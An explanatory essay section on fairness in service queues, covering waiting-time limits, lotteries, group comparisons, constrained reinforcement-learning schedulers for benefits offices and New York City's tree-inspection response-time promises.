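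The limit doesn't affect waits that are shorter than it. With a limit of 35 days, the least harmful order puts Cara last. She waits only 13 days, but suffers 52 units of harm, the most of anyone in the table. The office could limit harm instead of days. The lowest limit any order can meet is 35 units per person, and only the order that is best for the worst off meets it.

A guarantee also needs a second rule for people whose limit has already passed, such as moving them to the front of the queue. If the guarantee were 25 days, Ada's wait would have exceeded it before the caseworker started. An office that tried to keep as many people as possible within the limit would then have no reason to serve her.

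### Lotteries among equal claims

When two people have equally strong claims and only one can go first, there may be no reason to prefer either. Saunders (2008) argues in *The equality of lotteries* that a lottery is then fair because it gives people with equal claims equal chances. Saunders was responding to a public outcry in Brighton and Hove, England, over a lottery for school places.

Broome would extend the idea to unequal claims with a weighted lottery, where each person's chance matches the strength of their claim. If strength is harm per day, the chance of going first is 4/9 for Cara, 3/9 for Dan and 1/9 each for Ada and Ben. But two times in nine, the office would start with Ada or Ben, who are living on savings, while Cara fell further behind on her rent. Critics also doubt that anyone could calculate the right weights. Drawing lots only between Ada and Ben avoids the first problem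 and most of the second.

Holding a new lottery each time makes waits more uneven than serving people in order of arrival. In another of John and Millum's examples, ten people need a kidney, and each day one kidney arrives and one more person joins. If the hospital treats people in order of arrival, everyone after the first ten waits exactly ten days. If it instead picks one of the ten at random each day, the mean wait is still about ten days, but about 4% of people wait more than 30, and nobody can predict their own wait.

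John and Millum argue that a queue can be as fair as a lottery when the office has no reason to expect particular people to arrive first and fixed characteristics don't affect people's places. Saunders adds that a deliberate lottery is preferable when the "natural" one may be biased. An office could combine the two by treating everyone who applies in the same week as tied and drawing lots once to set their order. This removes the advantage of a fast internet connection on the morning applications open, but it doesn't help someone who hears about the program three months late.

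### Whom to compare, and in what

Each of these standards could apply to individuals, to the classes the office uses, or to groups. Suppose Ada and Cara need an interpreter, which is why their cases take so long, and Ben and Dan don't. In the least-harm order, the average harm is 33 for the people who need an interpreter and 6 for the others. If the office wants the best outcome for the worse-off *group*, it should take people in the order Cara, Ben, Ada, Dan, which brings the averages to 26 and 25.5. But Ada and Dan then suffer 36 units each, more than anyone does when the same standard applies to individuals. A group average can look good because the office serves some members quickly, so a group standard works better alongside a limit for individuals than in place of one.

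The office also has to choose between equal waits and equal harm. If Ada and Cara both waited 20 days, Cara would suffer four times as much harm as Ada, so equalizing the harm would mean making Cara's wait a quarter as long as Ada's. Equal harm seems closer to what people care about, but to measure it the office would need to ask about savings and debts. Those questions add to the administrative burden, and people who know how to describe their situation would benefit most. Relying on a few facts that the office can verify, such as an eviction notice, may be a reasonable compromise.

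How much this wait harms someone also differs from how badly off they are. Say Cara had a comfortable life until last month, while Ada has been poor for decades. Parfit distinguishes people who are worse off over their whole lives, people who are worse off now, and people whose needs are more urgent. Ada has priority on the first view and Cara on the other two. He tests this with a choice between treating a painful illness that occasionally strikes the rich and subsidizing seaside holidays for the poor. Everyone involved would prefer the holiday to that much relief from pain. Parfit doesn't think it absurd to relieve the pain first, but he says that view isn't egalitarian. For most offices, urgency is the practical choice, because a caseworker can't assess someone's whole life and a benefits queue is poorly suited to making up for it.

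Comparing groups requires data that the office may not have or may not be allowed to use. The law may set different rules for using a characteristic to decide who goes next and for using it to check the results afterward, so the office should get legal advice on each.

Even without group data, an office can limit the gap between groups' average waits by limiting the gap between its classes of cases. Suppose it has two classes, simple and complex, and the order within each has nothing to do with group membership. Groups' average waits then differ only because the groups have different shares of complex cases. The gap is largest when one group has only complex cases and the other only simple ones, and it then equals the gap between the classes. At the benefits office where simple claims wait 5 days and complex ones 80, no two groups can differ by more than 75 days on average. If the classes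 waited 10 and 60 days, the limit would be 50. The limit applies even to groups that nobody thought to record. It doesn't cover delays before people apply, and it doesn't hold if something within a class, such as a shortage of interpreters, slows some people down. The office can often deal with that by asking about the need directly. Asking applicants whether they want an interpreter helps them and doesn't require recording anyone's ethnicity.

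### Who may choose

By default, the person who writes the software makes this choice. They may know a lot about scheduling, but scheduling theory doesn't determine whether helping Cara justifies 8 more units of total harm.

Ethicists don't have obvious authority here either. Filleul and Racine (2025), in *Envisioning a Living Ethics Approach to the Allocation of Scarce Resources*, respond to a proposal that a mental health center serve the most recent referrals first. They call the proposal original and provocative, but say it has the same difficulties as other approaches in which experts deduce the rule. A Financial Advisor column, *Maybe Vaccine Line-Jumping Isn't So Bad*, made a cruder version of this complaint during the Covid-19 pandemic, when officials set most vaccine priorities by decree with little public debate.

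For a public benefit, the choice probably belongs to the legislature, or to an agency head who answers to it, after hearing from applicants and caseworkers. Analysts can show what each option would do, as the table does for the four applicants. But consultation has its own bias, because people who gave up or never applied are hard to invite, and those who have just lost their place will speak up more than those who gained one. A majority with simple cases could also vote to make everyone else wait, which is a good reason to set a maximum wait for every class before debating the rest. A private company has more freedom, at least where customers can go elsewhere, but it should still tell them which rule it uses.

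The office should be able to give its public justification to the person who comes off worst, who is Ada under the least-harm order. She should be able to learn that she will wait 38 days, that she would have waited 30 in order of arrival, and that the office accepted this because the change spares Cara and Dan much more harm than it causes her. She should also be able to find out when the office started counting her wait, why her harm score is 1, and how to contest it. The office should also be able to tell her what it will do if more urgent cases keep arriving, and until it can, it hasn't finished choosing its standard.

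## Write the choice into an objective the system can optimize

Suppose the legislature decides that people with complex claims should wait no more than 60 days on average. A programmer given only that rule would still have to decide whose waits count, when each wait starts and what happens when the office falls behind, and any of those decisions can make the limit ineffective.

### A complete specification

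The table settles eight items for the invented benefits office, which receives 1,000 simple and 200 complex claims a month.

| Item | Entry for the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Population | Everyone who tries to apply, by any channel, counted in the month of their first attempt |
| Clock | Starts at the first recorded attempt and stops when a caseworker starts on the claim; requests for documents don't pause it |
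| Statistic | The mean wait for each class and, for complex claims, the average of the worst-off 5% over 12 months |
| Threshold | Simple: a mean of 30 days. Complex: a mean of 60 days, and 120 for the worst-off 5% |
| Classes and groups | The limits apply to each class; an auditor compares waits by language, disability and neighborhood every quarter |
| Refusals and dropouts | If someone reapplies within six months of a refusal over paperwork, the clock continues from their first attempt; someone who gives up counts as waiting 180 days, unless they say they no longer need the benefit |
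| Overload | Both limits stretch in the same proportion, and within 30 days the agency head adds staff or announces longer limits |
| Notice | Applicants learn their class, their expected date and how to contest either; the public gets all the figures monthly |

The first entry has to define the population broadly, because the system has no incentive to shorten the waits of anyone left out. *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (Sun, Tierney and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator of a children's heart-ultrasound lab, built to train scheduling software. Simulated patients who arrive after closing time add nothing to its waiting penalty. That probably does little harm in the lab, since the scheduler can't make patients arrive late. But if benefits software doesn't count people whose forms it sends back as incomplete, it could shorten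 its recorded waits by sending back more forms. The entry on refusals is there for a similar reason, since a denial would also end a recorded wait. Staff in Indiana's automated welfare offices sometimes recommended premature denials to look timely.

The objective also needs a waiting time for people who drop out. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a call center and counts the wait of a caller who hangs up as the time until they hung up. Its overall objective penalizes hang-ups separately, but its fairness limit compares only the two groups' waits, so a group that gives up quickly would look well served. The benefits office instead counts each dropout as a wait of 180 days. The figure has to be above the 120-day limit, or the office could meet that limit by driving away everyone with a difficult claim.

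Liu, Hu and colleagues also measured how much data it takes to check a fairness limit. In one test, they searched ten policies for the best one that kept the gap between two groups within a limit. When waits were heavy-tailed, a limit on the gap in CVaR, the average among the worst-off share, required more than three times as much simulated data as a limit on the gap in means. With unlimited data, both limits would have led to the same policy. They also proved that the data needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the limit and the nearest value at which the best policy would change, so halving that distance quadruples the data. The benefits office gets 200 complex claims a month, so the worst-off 5% are ten people a month, too few to judge a policy by, but 120 over 12 months.

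To carry out the overload rule, the office can rank claims by the share of their waiting limit they have used. A simple claim that has waited 15 of its 30 days ranks equally with a complex one that has waited 30 of its 60. Queueing theorists call this accumulating priority, because each case gains priority at a steady rate that depends on its class. *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (2020) proves that as the load approaches capacity, the classes' mean waits become inversely proportional to those rates. Near capacity, complex claims would therefore wait about twice as long as simple ones. If simple claims always went first, people with complex claims would bear nearly all of the increase in waiting.

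### Whether the limits are possible

An office should find out whether any service rule can meet its limits before it trains software to try. For mean waits this takes one line of arithmetic. In the one-caseworker office, which gets four 6-minute cases and one 30-minute case an hour, the conservation law fixes 0.4 times the mean simple wait plus 0.5 times the mean complex wait at 78.3. Capping the complex wait at 120 minutes therefore gives a simple wait of

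*(78.3 − 0.5 × 120) / 0.4 ≈ 46 minutes*

When simple cases always go first, they wait 14.5 minutes and complex cases wait 145 minutes. The cap shortens the wait for complex cases by 25 minutes, but lengthens it for simple cases by 31 minutes and raises the overall mean from about 41 minutes to 61.

Accumulating priority can produce exactly these waits. By Kleinrock's formula for such rules, complex cases must gain priority at 5/16 the rate of simple ones, so a simple case that has waited 10 minutes ranks equal to a complex one that has waited 32. Bilodeau and Stanford (2020), in *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue*, used the same conservation law to help hospitals choose these rates. They also found that, for certain healthcare targets, letting patients gain priority as soon as they arrive is always better than making them wait before they start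 to gain it.

Extra capacity shortens waits much more. If the caseworker works 10% faster and still takes simple cases first, the load falls from 0.9 to 0.82. Simple cases then wait about 11 minutes and complex ones about 62, both shorter than with the cap or before it. Faster work usually costs money and reordering costs almost nothing, but a designer who reports only the best order for the present staff leaves out the most effective option.

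A pair of limits is possible only if 0.4 times the simple limit plus 0.5 times the complex limit, both in minutes, is at least 78.3. Each limit must also be at least as long as that class would wait if it always went first, which is 14.5 minutes for simple cases and 17.4 for complex ones. A one-hour limit for both classes gives only 54, so no order of service can meet it. First come, first served would meet it if the caseworker worked 4% faster.

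The benefits office fails the same check. Suppose the same staff handle both classes and a complex claim takes eight times as much work as a simple one. Complex claims then bring in 1.6 times as much work as simple ones each month. At today's waits of 5 days for simple claims and 80 for complex ones, the conserved sum is 5 + 1.6 × 80 = 133, but the limits in the table allow only 30 + 1.6 × 60 = 126. The office could raise the limit for simple claims to 37 days or reduce the work waiting in line by about 5%, which takes only a little extra capacity near full load.

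This check covers means only. For limits on the longest waits, an office generally has to simulate.

### Five ways to write the limit

There are several ways to write the same concern for people with complex cases into an objective. In the table, *W* is the overall mean wait in minutes, *W₁* and *W₂* are the mean waits for simple and complex cases, and the last column shows the result in the one-caseworker office.

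| Form | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | Minimize *W + w(W₂ − 120)⁺* | *W₂* is 145 if *w* is below 0.8 and 120 if it is above |
| Hard cap | Minimize *W* with *W₂* ≤ 120, or with every single wait ≤ *L* | The first gives 46 and 120; nobody can guarantee the second |
| Chance constraint | Minimize *W* with at most 10% of complex cases waiting over 240 | Simple-first fails (about 20%); first come, first served passes (7%) |
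| CVaR limit | Minimize *W* with an average of at most 480 for the worst-off 5% of complex cases | Simple-first fails (632); first come, first served passes (374) |
| Worst group | Minimize the larger of *W₁* and *W₂* | Both are 87, as under first come, first served |

The penalty takes effect only when its weight exceeds 0.8, because each minute cut from the complex wait adds 0.8 minutes to the overall mean. That threshold depends on the mix of cases. If complex cases rose from 20% to 30% of arrivals, the threshold would rise to 1.2, and a weight of 1 that had fully enforced the limit would stop having any effect, even with no change to the program.

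A cap on every wait fails for a different reason. When people arrive at random, enough of them will eventually arrive close together that somebody waits longer than *L*. An office that promises such a cap needs a rule for the exceptions, as the earlier example of Ada showed.

A chance constraint is another way to write a percentile target, so once a wait passes 240 minutes, further delay adds no penalty. A percentile can also move in the opposite direction from CVaR. *Chasing Tails* (2026) gives an example in which heavier traffic on a line shared by two servers raised the 80th percentile of waits by 9.9% but lowered CVaR by 5.5%. When each server had its own line, both measures rose.

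A limit on the mean wait also doesn't limit the longest waits, so an office that cares about both has to write both into the objective. The caseworker could meet the 120-minute cap by choosing a rule at random each time the office empties, taking simple cases first with 57% probability and otherwise following arrival order. The mean wait for complex cases would be 120 minutes, but the 5% who wait longest would wait at least 521 minutes on average, because their average can't be lower than the weighted average of the two rules' figures, 632 and 374 minutes.

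The worst-group form needs no threshold, so it is attractive when nobody can agree on one, but here it more than doubles the overall mean wait compared with simple-first. An office can relax it by minimizing the largest ratio of a wait to its limit, which lets classes with longer limits wait longer.

### Why adding up delay isn't enough

Software usually learns a policy through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to increase its expected total reward. The obvious reward for a queue subtracts one point per minute for each person waiting. Sun and colleagues used this kind of reward in their ultrasound lab, based on the number of patients waiting at each step. Their learned policy did about as well as the best simple rule, but no better.

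Such a reward adds up to minus the sum of everyone's waits. The total is −1,000 if 100 people wait 10 minutes each, and also if 98 people don't wait at all and two wait 500 minutes each. Training on this reward therefore doesn't favor either outcome, no matter how much data is added.

Most reinforcement learning also discounts the future, which makes this worse. Suppose each minute counts 1% less than the one before. If everyone starts waiting at the same time, the hundred short waits add up to a penalty of 956 points and the two long ones to 199. The software would now score better by leaving two people in line all day, because most of their wait is far enough in the future to count for almost nothing.

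One remedy is to raise the penalty per minute as a case gets older. If the penalty per minute equals the number of minutes waited so far, the total penalty for a wait of *t* minutes is *t*²/2. Without discounting, the hundred short waits then total 5,000 points and the two long ones 250,000. The software has to track each case's age, which a simple count of people in line doesn't include.

But this still doesn't express a limit. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can combine several goals only as a sum with fixed weights. Except in degenerate cases, it can't rank policies by their worst result across goals, or by one goal subject to a minimum on another. The result is about ranking all policies correctly. A designer who already knew the best policy could usually write a reward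 that leads to it, but wouldn't then need training. Skalse and Abate add that specialized algorithms can still solve many of these problems.

### A weight that rises while the limit is broken

The most common of these algorithms keeps the weighted sum but adjusts the weight during training. The weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, here *m*. For the 120-minute cap, the algorithm repeats three steps:

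1. Find the policy that minimizes *W + m(W₂ − 120)* for the current *m*.
2. Run that policy, usually in a simulator, and measure *W₂*.
3. Replace *m* with *m + k(W₂ − 120)*, or with zero if that is negative, where *k* is a small step size.

So *m* rises while complex cases wait too long and falls when they wait less than the limit. With *k* = 0.01 and a start at zero, the one-caseworker office goes through these rounds:

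| Round | *m* | Best policy | *W₂* | *W₂* − 120 | New *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Simple first | 145 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Simple first | 145 | 25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | Simple first | 145 | 25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | Simple first | 145 | 25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | Complex first | 17.4 | −102.6 | 0 |

Then the cycle starts again. Over the five rounds, complex cases wait 119.5 minutes on average and simple ones 46, almost exactly what the cap calls for. But the policy breaks the limit in four of the rounds, and in the other, people with simple cases wait 174 minutes. Anyone who stopped training at a random moment and deployed the latest policy would get one extreme or the other.

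Practical versions change the policy a little at a time instead of solving for the best one in each round. In the usual arrangement, which *SGPC* (2026) describes, one neural network estimates the future reward of each action, and a second estimates the future amount of the quantity being limited, which here would be waiting by complex cases. The system shifts the policy toward actions with a high reward minus *m* times that amount, then adjusts *m*, and repeats both steps.

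This smooths the jumps but doesn't remove the cycling. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the standard multiplier works like a controller that reacts only to the sum of past errors, so it keeps penalizing the system after the violation has ended. They added a term for the current violation and another for how fast it is changing, which made training steadier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalizes both the standard and PID methods and reduces the oscillation further. Its tests, like most in this field, were in simulation.

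Software that learns this way breaks the limit before it learns to stay within it. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), the controller first followed electricity demand and violated its temperature limits, and it stayed within them only as the multipliers grew. An office should therefore train the software in a simulator, not on applicants. In the same study, small fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2 left violations high, and the learned multipliers produced the lowest violation rate.

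A multiplier that keeps rising is a sign that the limit is impossible to meet and the overload rule should take over. If the office demanded a mean wait of 15 minutes for complex cases, which average 17.4 minutes even when they always go first, *m* would rise forever and simple cases would stay at the back. In *FREESH*, a scheduler for AI services by He, Fang and colleagues (2025), a similar multiplier rises while requests need more output than the hardware can produce, and the chips run faster in response. The equivalent for an office is to call in more staff.

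Designers sometimes put a ceiling on the multiplier so that it can't outweigh the rest of the objective. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the ceiling at the largest tested value that keeps the average reward above 75% of what it would be with no multiplier. In the paper's tasks, which include simulated robots, the average multiplier peaked early at 25–46% of the ceiling and then slowly declined, so the ceiling seems to have done little harm. In the one-caseworker office, though, a ceiling below 0.8 would leave the limit with no effect. Setting the ceiling means deciding how much throughput the system may give up to meet the limit, and that decision belongs in the specification.

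### Learning to limit the tail

The same method works for a CVaR limit. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses a multiplier to build the limit into the reward at each step, and *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) uses a CVaR limit to train four-legged robots. The main difficulty is data, because, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, only the cases in the tail carry information about the constraint.

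The closest example to a benefits queue comes from scheduling AI agents, which work through a task in many turns and need a language model for each. *Decoupling Readiness from Release for Tail-Aware Scheduling of Agentic LLM Workflows* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) minimizes a weighted sum of the mean completion time and its CVaR. It shows that this is equivalent to adding a penalty for every minute a task is unfinished, at a rate that jumps when the task's age passes a cutoff. If the mean has a weight of 1 and the CVaR of the worst-off share *q* has a weight of *κ*, the penalty is 1 per minute before the cutoff and 1 + *κ*/*q* after it. The scheduler divides each task's penalty rate by the estimated work in its next turn and picks the task with the highest result, much like the *cμ* rule. It estimates the cutoff from the tasks it has finished.

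In the one-caseworker office, with *q* at 5%, a new simple case would score 1/6 and an overdue complex one (1 + 20*κ*)/30. The complex case goes first only if *κ* is above 0.2. With a smaller weight, including the tail in the objective would not change the order of these cases.

Under heavy load, the scheduler reduced the 95th-percentile completion time by up to 71% compared with sending every turn to the model at once. Part of that gain comes from holding turns back so that the scheduler can still reorder them. Because the objective is a weighted sum, it does not guarantee any particular limit on waiting, so Feng and colleagues add a separate rule that moves a turn to the front of the eligible turns once it has waited a set time.

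When people leave before anyone serves them, a limit on waits may matter less than a minimum on how many people get served. *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling* (2026) sets requirements for the share of jobs in each class that finish before their deadlines. The scheduler keeps a running "fairness deficit" and uses it to help rank jobs. The deficit works much like a multiplier.

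### Protecting groups nobody recorded

A CVaR limit also caps the average wait of any sufficiently large group, even if the office doesn't know who belongs to it. If the 10% of applicants who wait longest wait 90 days on average, no group that makes up at least 10% of applicants can have a mean wait above 90 days, because no other tenth of the applicants can have a higher average wait.

An influential version of this idea comes from Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They were concerned with software such as speech recognition, which makes more errors for some groups of users. If those users give up, the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the software gets even worse for the ones who stay. Instead of the average loss, they minimize

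*c + K √E[((ℓ − c)⁺)²]*

where *ℓ* is the loss for one user, *c* is a cutoff that the method chooses, and *K* is a constant that gets larger as the smallest group to protect gets smaller. Losses below the cutoff don't count, and those above it count by their squares. The result is an upper limit on the average loss of every group of at least that size. For waits, *ℓ* would be a person's wait, and the formula would put even more emphasis on the very longest waits than CVaR does.

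They tested it on an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with 1,000 paid participants. When African-American English was the minority dialect, median satisfaction among its users rose from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share who would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. The figures for the majority fell slightly. The researchers simulated how the numbers of users would change over time because a live test would have cost too much.

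Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using the method for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions, because the people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination. The warning seems to apply to benefits too, since the worst-off tenth could be mostly people with one rare type of claim, while a larger group with a moderately long wait gets no help. Bad data is another problem, because a mistyped date that shows a 40-year wait looks the same as a person who urgently needs help. People who have already left don't appear in the training data, so the office still has to count its dropouts.

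### A learned system for New York complaints

Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling the Queue*, applied reinforcement learning to complaints about boilers, elevators, heating and other matters that New York City's Department of Buildings handles. Their software recommends what staff should do with each complaint, such as escalate it, defer it or combine it with others. The reward is a weighted sum of terms for speed, cost, equity and keeping housing units in use. The equity term is

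*−| nʰ/Nʰ − nˡ/Nˡ |*

where *n* is the number of correct escalations, *N* is the estimated number of problems, and the letters *h* and *l* stand for high-income and low-income neighborhoods.

This term depends on whose complaints get escalated and leaves out how long anyone waits. An escalated complaint still has to wait for an inspector, and the software escalates many. In a test on 167,379 boiler records, one version escalated 59,439 to find 13,001 defects. The term also equals zero when no complaints from either area are escalated, so other terms have to prevent that.

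Aldridge and colleagues argue that equity should be an objective of equal standing, not a constraint, and cite Liu and Garg's finding that city inspections can be made equitable with little sacrifice of other goals. But they also recommend suspending the software if the gap between groups exceeds 0.05, which is in effect a constraint, and possibly a loose one. If 6% of problems in rich areas and 1% in poor areas led to a correct escalation, the gap would be 0.05 and the software could stay in use.

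They report that with the equity term, one of their algorithms came close to parity across income levels, with about 4–7% less throughput. The paper doesn't include a table for this result or give the size of the gap before and after, so it is hard to know how much the gap narrowed. A throughput loss of this size can also lengthen waits substantially. If the caseworker in the earlier example did 4–7% less work per hour, the mean wait under first come, first served would rise from 87 minutes to between 151 and 312 minutes.

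A more serious problem is that the paper's correction for under-reporting appears to adjust estimates of need in the wrong direction. It relies on the street-tree study by Liu and colleagues, in which many duplicate reports about the same problem are a sign that residents report quickly. But Aldridge and colleagues calculate the reporting rate as 1 − *D/C*, where *C* is the number of reports and *D* the number of duplicates, and divide *C* by that rate to estimate need. More duplicates therefore lower the calculated reporting rate and raise the estimated need.

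| | Neighborhood A | Neighborhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 100 |
| Duplicates among them | 50 | 10 |
| Distinct problems reported | 50 | 90 |
| Reporting rate, as printed | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Estimated problems, as printed | 200 | 111 |
| Estimated problems, if duplicates signal fast reporting | 63 | 466 |

The last row assumes that the number of reports per problem follows a Poisson distribution with the same mean for every problem in a neighborhood. Under that assumption, A's average of two reports per reported problem implies that about 20% of its problems go unreported, compared with 81% in B. These percentages are sensitive to the assumption, but the original method also implies that a larger share goes unreported in B than in A. The printed formula would send more escalations to neighborhoods that already report quickly, which in New York tend to be richer.

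It isn't clear whether this affected the results. The paper presents the correction as part of the reward, but later lists applying the duplicate-report method to the department's data as its highest-priority extension. If the researchers trained the software on raw complaint counts, the error didn't distort the reported figures, but "parity" then means parity per complaint, which is the measure they call biased.

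The elevator results also differ between the text and the table. The text gives an average reward of about −446,000 for the department's current rule and −459,119 for one of the learned policies, while the table gives −413,777 and −431,596. Both give −463,117 for the other learned policy. Whichever figures are right, the current rule did better than both learned policies.

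## A case worked through: response-time promises in New York City

New York City tells residents how soon it will act on a report of a fallen branch or a sidewalk lifted by tree roots. This promise is a service-level agreement (SLA), a commitment to handle a stated share of cases within a stated time. City agencies have had to set SLAs for requests to the 311 line since 2008, and anyone can look them up in NYC Open Data's *311 Service Level Agreements* (2021).

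The city's Department of Parks and Recreation (NYC Parks) also reports how often it meets its promised response times for tree requests. The table shows the share of requests on which it took a first action on time in fiscal 2025, which ended in June 2025, and in the next four months.

| Request | Promised time | Target | Fiscal 2025 | July–October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen branch | 8 days | 95% | 83% | 80% |
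| Dead or dying tree | 7 days (30 if recently planted) | 90% | 75% | 68% |
| Branches hitting a building | 30 days | 95% | 28% | 81% |
| Root, sewer or sidewalk problem | 30 days | 85% | 12% | 27% |

NYC Parks figures for the same four months of 2024 show that the result for branches hitting buildings rose from 38% to 81% in a year, while the results for the other three types of request fell. Inspectors may have moved from those requests to ones about branches hitting buildings, though several storms in the later period could also have affected the results.

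The department's record on repairs looks much better, with 96% of the most urgent jobs done within 7 days. Those 7 days start at the inspection, according to NYC Parks' *Managing Tree Risk*, so a dangerous tree that waited two months for an inspector and six days for a crew would count as on time.

*Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (Liu and Garg, 2024) studied the wait for that inspection. The published SLA was 14 days for hazards and 8 days for illegal damage to trees, yet inspectors generally reached hazards sooner than illegal damage. Of the 2021 illegal-damage reports in Queens that got an inspection, half waited at least 88 days and a quarter waited at least 427. The figures for Brooklyn were 7 and 25 days. Department staff told the researchers that the SLAs were too inaccurate to guide their work.

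### Two levers

Some cities base their promises on past performance. Houston, for example, sets each one at a level its departments can meet 90% of the time. These promises are realistic, but if a neighborhood has always had too few inspectors, the city promises its residents a longer wait. Promises set by political bargaining may be fairer in principle, but the agency may lack the staff to keep them.

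Liu and Garg choose the promises and the staffing together. In their model, the city decides how many inspectors each borough gets and what share of their time to guarantee to each category of request. These decisions limit what managers can do from day to day, because inspectors work out of local offices and it can take years to revise a borough's budget.

If a category has no requests waiting, its inspectors help with the others. A category with requests waiting always gets at least its share of the inspectors' time, so a pile of pruning requests can't crowd out hazards. Within each category, inspectors handle requests in order of arrival.

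### What a promise costs

Suppose one category in one borough receives *s* requests a day, and its share of the inspectors can handle *c* a day. Requests arrive at random, as a Poisson process, and inspection times are exponentially distributed. For any open request, each inspection that finishes then has the same chance, 1 − *s/c*, of being its own. Inspections finish at a rate of *c* a day, so the request's own inspection finishes at a constant rate of *c − s*. The probability that the response time *T* exceeds *z* days is therefore

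*P(T > z) = e^(−(c − s)z)*

The true probability can be lower, because the category sometimes borrows inspectors from others. If the city promises a response within *z* days and accepts that a share *α* of responses will be late, it can keep the promise when this expression is at most *α*. Taking logarithms gives

*c ≥ s + a/z*, where *a = ln(1/α)*

The category needs *s* to keep up with its requests and another *a/z* to answer them promptly. Adding this up over all categories and boroughs, with a citywide capacity of *C*, gives

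*Σ a/z ≤ C − Σ s*

The right-hand side is the city's spare capacity, which all the promises share. If 5% of responses may be late, *a* is about 3, so a 6-day promise uses half an inspection a day of that capacity and a 3-day promise uses a whole one. Allowing only 1% to be late would take about 50% more. The number of requests doesn't appear in *a/z*, so a promise uses the same amount of spare capacity whether 4 people a day rely on it or 40.

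If requests take up all the inspection capacity, the city cannot promise a response within any finite time. Requests exceeded capacity in New York in 2019, when the department completed 48,340 inspections for 75,076 requests, or about 64%. In 2026, NYLCV, an environmental advocacy group, called for 227 more forestry staff to work through more than 20,000 uninspected tree conditions. Unless the city hires more staff, it can free up capacity for promises only by leaving some requests uninspected, and the promises then cover only the rest. If inspectors visit 80% of reported trees and reach 95% of those on time, only 76% of the people who made a report get a response within the promised time.

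### Two boroughs

Suppose a busy borough has 4 incidents a day and a quiet one has 1, all equally risky. The city can inspect 6 a day, so it has one unit of spare capacity. Each borough's burden is its daily number of incidents times the days promised. If the busy borough gets a share *e* of the spare capacity, the promises are 3/*e* and 3/(1 − *e*) days, and the total burden is

*4 × 3/e + 3/(1 − e)*

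This is lowest when *e* is two-thirds, which gives promises of 4.5 and 9 days. The busy borough has four times as many incidents but gets only twice as much spare capacity. In general, a borough's most efficient share of spare capacity is proportional to the square root of the product of its number of incidents and their risk.

| Policy | Busy borough | Quiet borough | Gap | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
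| Most efficient | 4.5 days | 9 days | 4.5 days | 27 |
| Compromise | 5 days | 7.5 days | 2.5 days | 27.5 |
| Equal promises | 6 days | 6 days | 0 | 30 |
| Quiet borough favored | 9 days | 4.5 days | 4.5 days | 40.5 |
| One citywide team | 3 days | 3 days | 0 | 15 |

The quiet borough's promise is twice as long for equally dangerous incidents because shortening a promise takes the same spare capacity in either borough but helps four times as many people in the busy one. Equal promises raise the total burden from 27 to 30. The relative increase, here 11%, is the "price of equity". Promising 9 days in both boroughs would also be equal but needlessly slow, so Liu and Garg use the equal policy with the lowest total burden.

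The compromise closes almost half of the gap and raises the burden by only 2%, because small moves away from the most efficient policy add little to it. A city that starts from a poor policy can improve on both measures at once. If it has been favoring the quiet borough, switching to equal promises removes the gap and cuts the burden by a quarter, because most of the people waiting were waiting too long.

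The price of equity depends on how different the boroughs are. It would be zero if both had the same number of incidents. If the busy borough had 16 a day instead of 4, with the same spare capacity, it would be 36%. With two boroughs, it approaches 100% as the difference grows. Aldridge and colleagues say the 4–7% loss in their study of building complaints is consistent with Liu and Garg's theoretical bound, but the theory doesn't guarantee a loss that small.

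Doubling spare capacity would halve every promised response time in the example, so equal promises would add 1.5 to the burden instead of 3. That would still be an 11% increase, because the total burden would also be halved.

### Pooling the inspectors

In the last row of the table, one team serves both boroughs from a single line. The city then needs spare capacity for one promise instead of two, so it can use the whole unit to promise everyone a response within 3 days. Liu and Garg proved that in their model, pooling shortens the most efficient promise for every category in every borough. It helps most when the boroughs are similar.

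The size of this gain matters because NYC Parks has been centralizing control of its inspectors. In the simulation described below, pooling improved efficiency by only 5.1%, less than half the price of equity. Liu and Garg say their theory predicts that the price of equity will exceed the gain from pooling, because New York's boroughs differ so much. But their formulas would give a gain of about 78% from pooling and a price of equity of about 11% if the city inspected every request and each category had the same split between boroughs as the 2019 total.

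The simulated gain is probably small for other reasons. The simulation shares inspectors across the city but keeps a separate line for each borough and category, and pooling adds few inspections when inspectors are nearly always busy. Even the 5.1% gain assumes that inspectors lose no time moving between boroughs.

### Simulating the department

The formulas require steady random arrivals and enough capacity, and New York has neither. Liu and Garg therefore built a simulation that uses the actual requests from 2019, day by day, and the number of inspections the department carried out each day. A policy sets how those inspections are divided among boroughs and categories. It also sets the chance that a borough drops a waiting request at its periodic reviews, which happen every 26 to 80 days depending on the borough.

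The score for a request depends on its category and borough:

*cost = r × [π × (median delay) + (1 − π) × 100]*

Here *π* is the share of requests that get an inspection and *r* is the category's priority weight. An uninspected request therefore counts as a 100-day delay. The weights range from 10 for hazards to 4 for pruning and for root, sewer and sidewalk problems. Liu and Garg set them in consultation with the department, whose recorded risk ratings hardly differ between categories.

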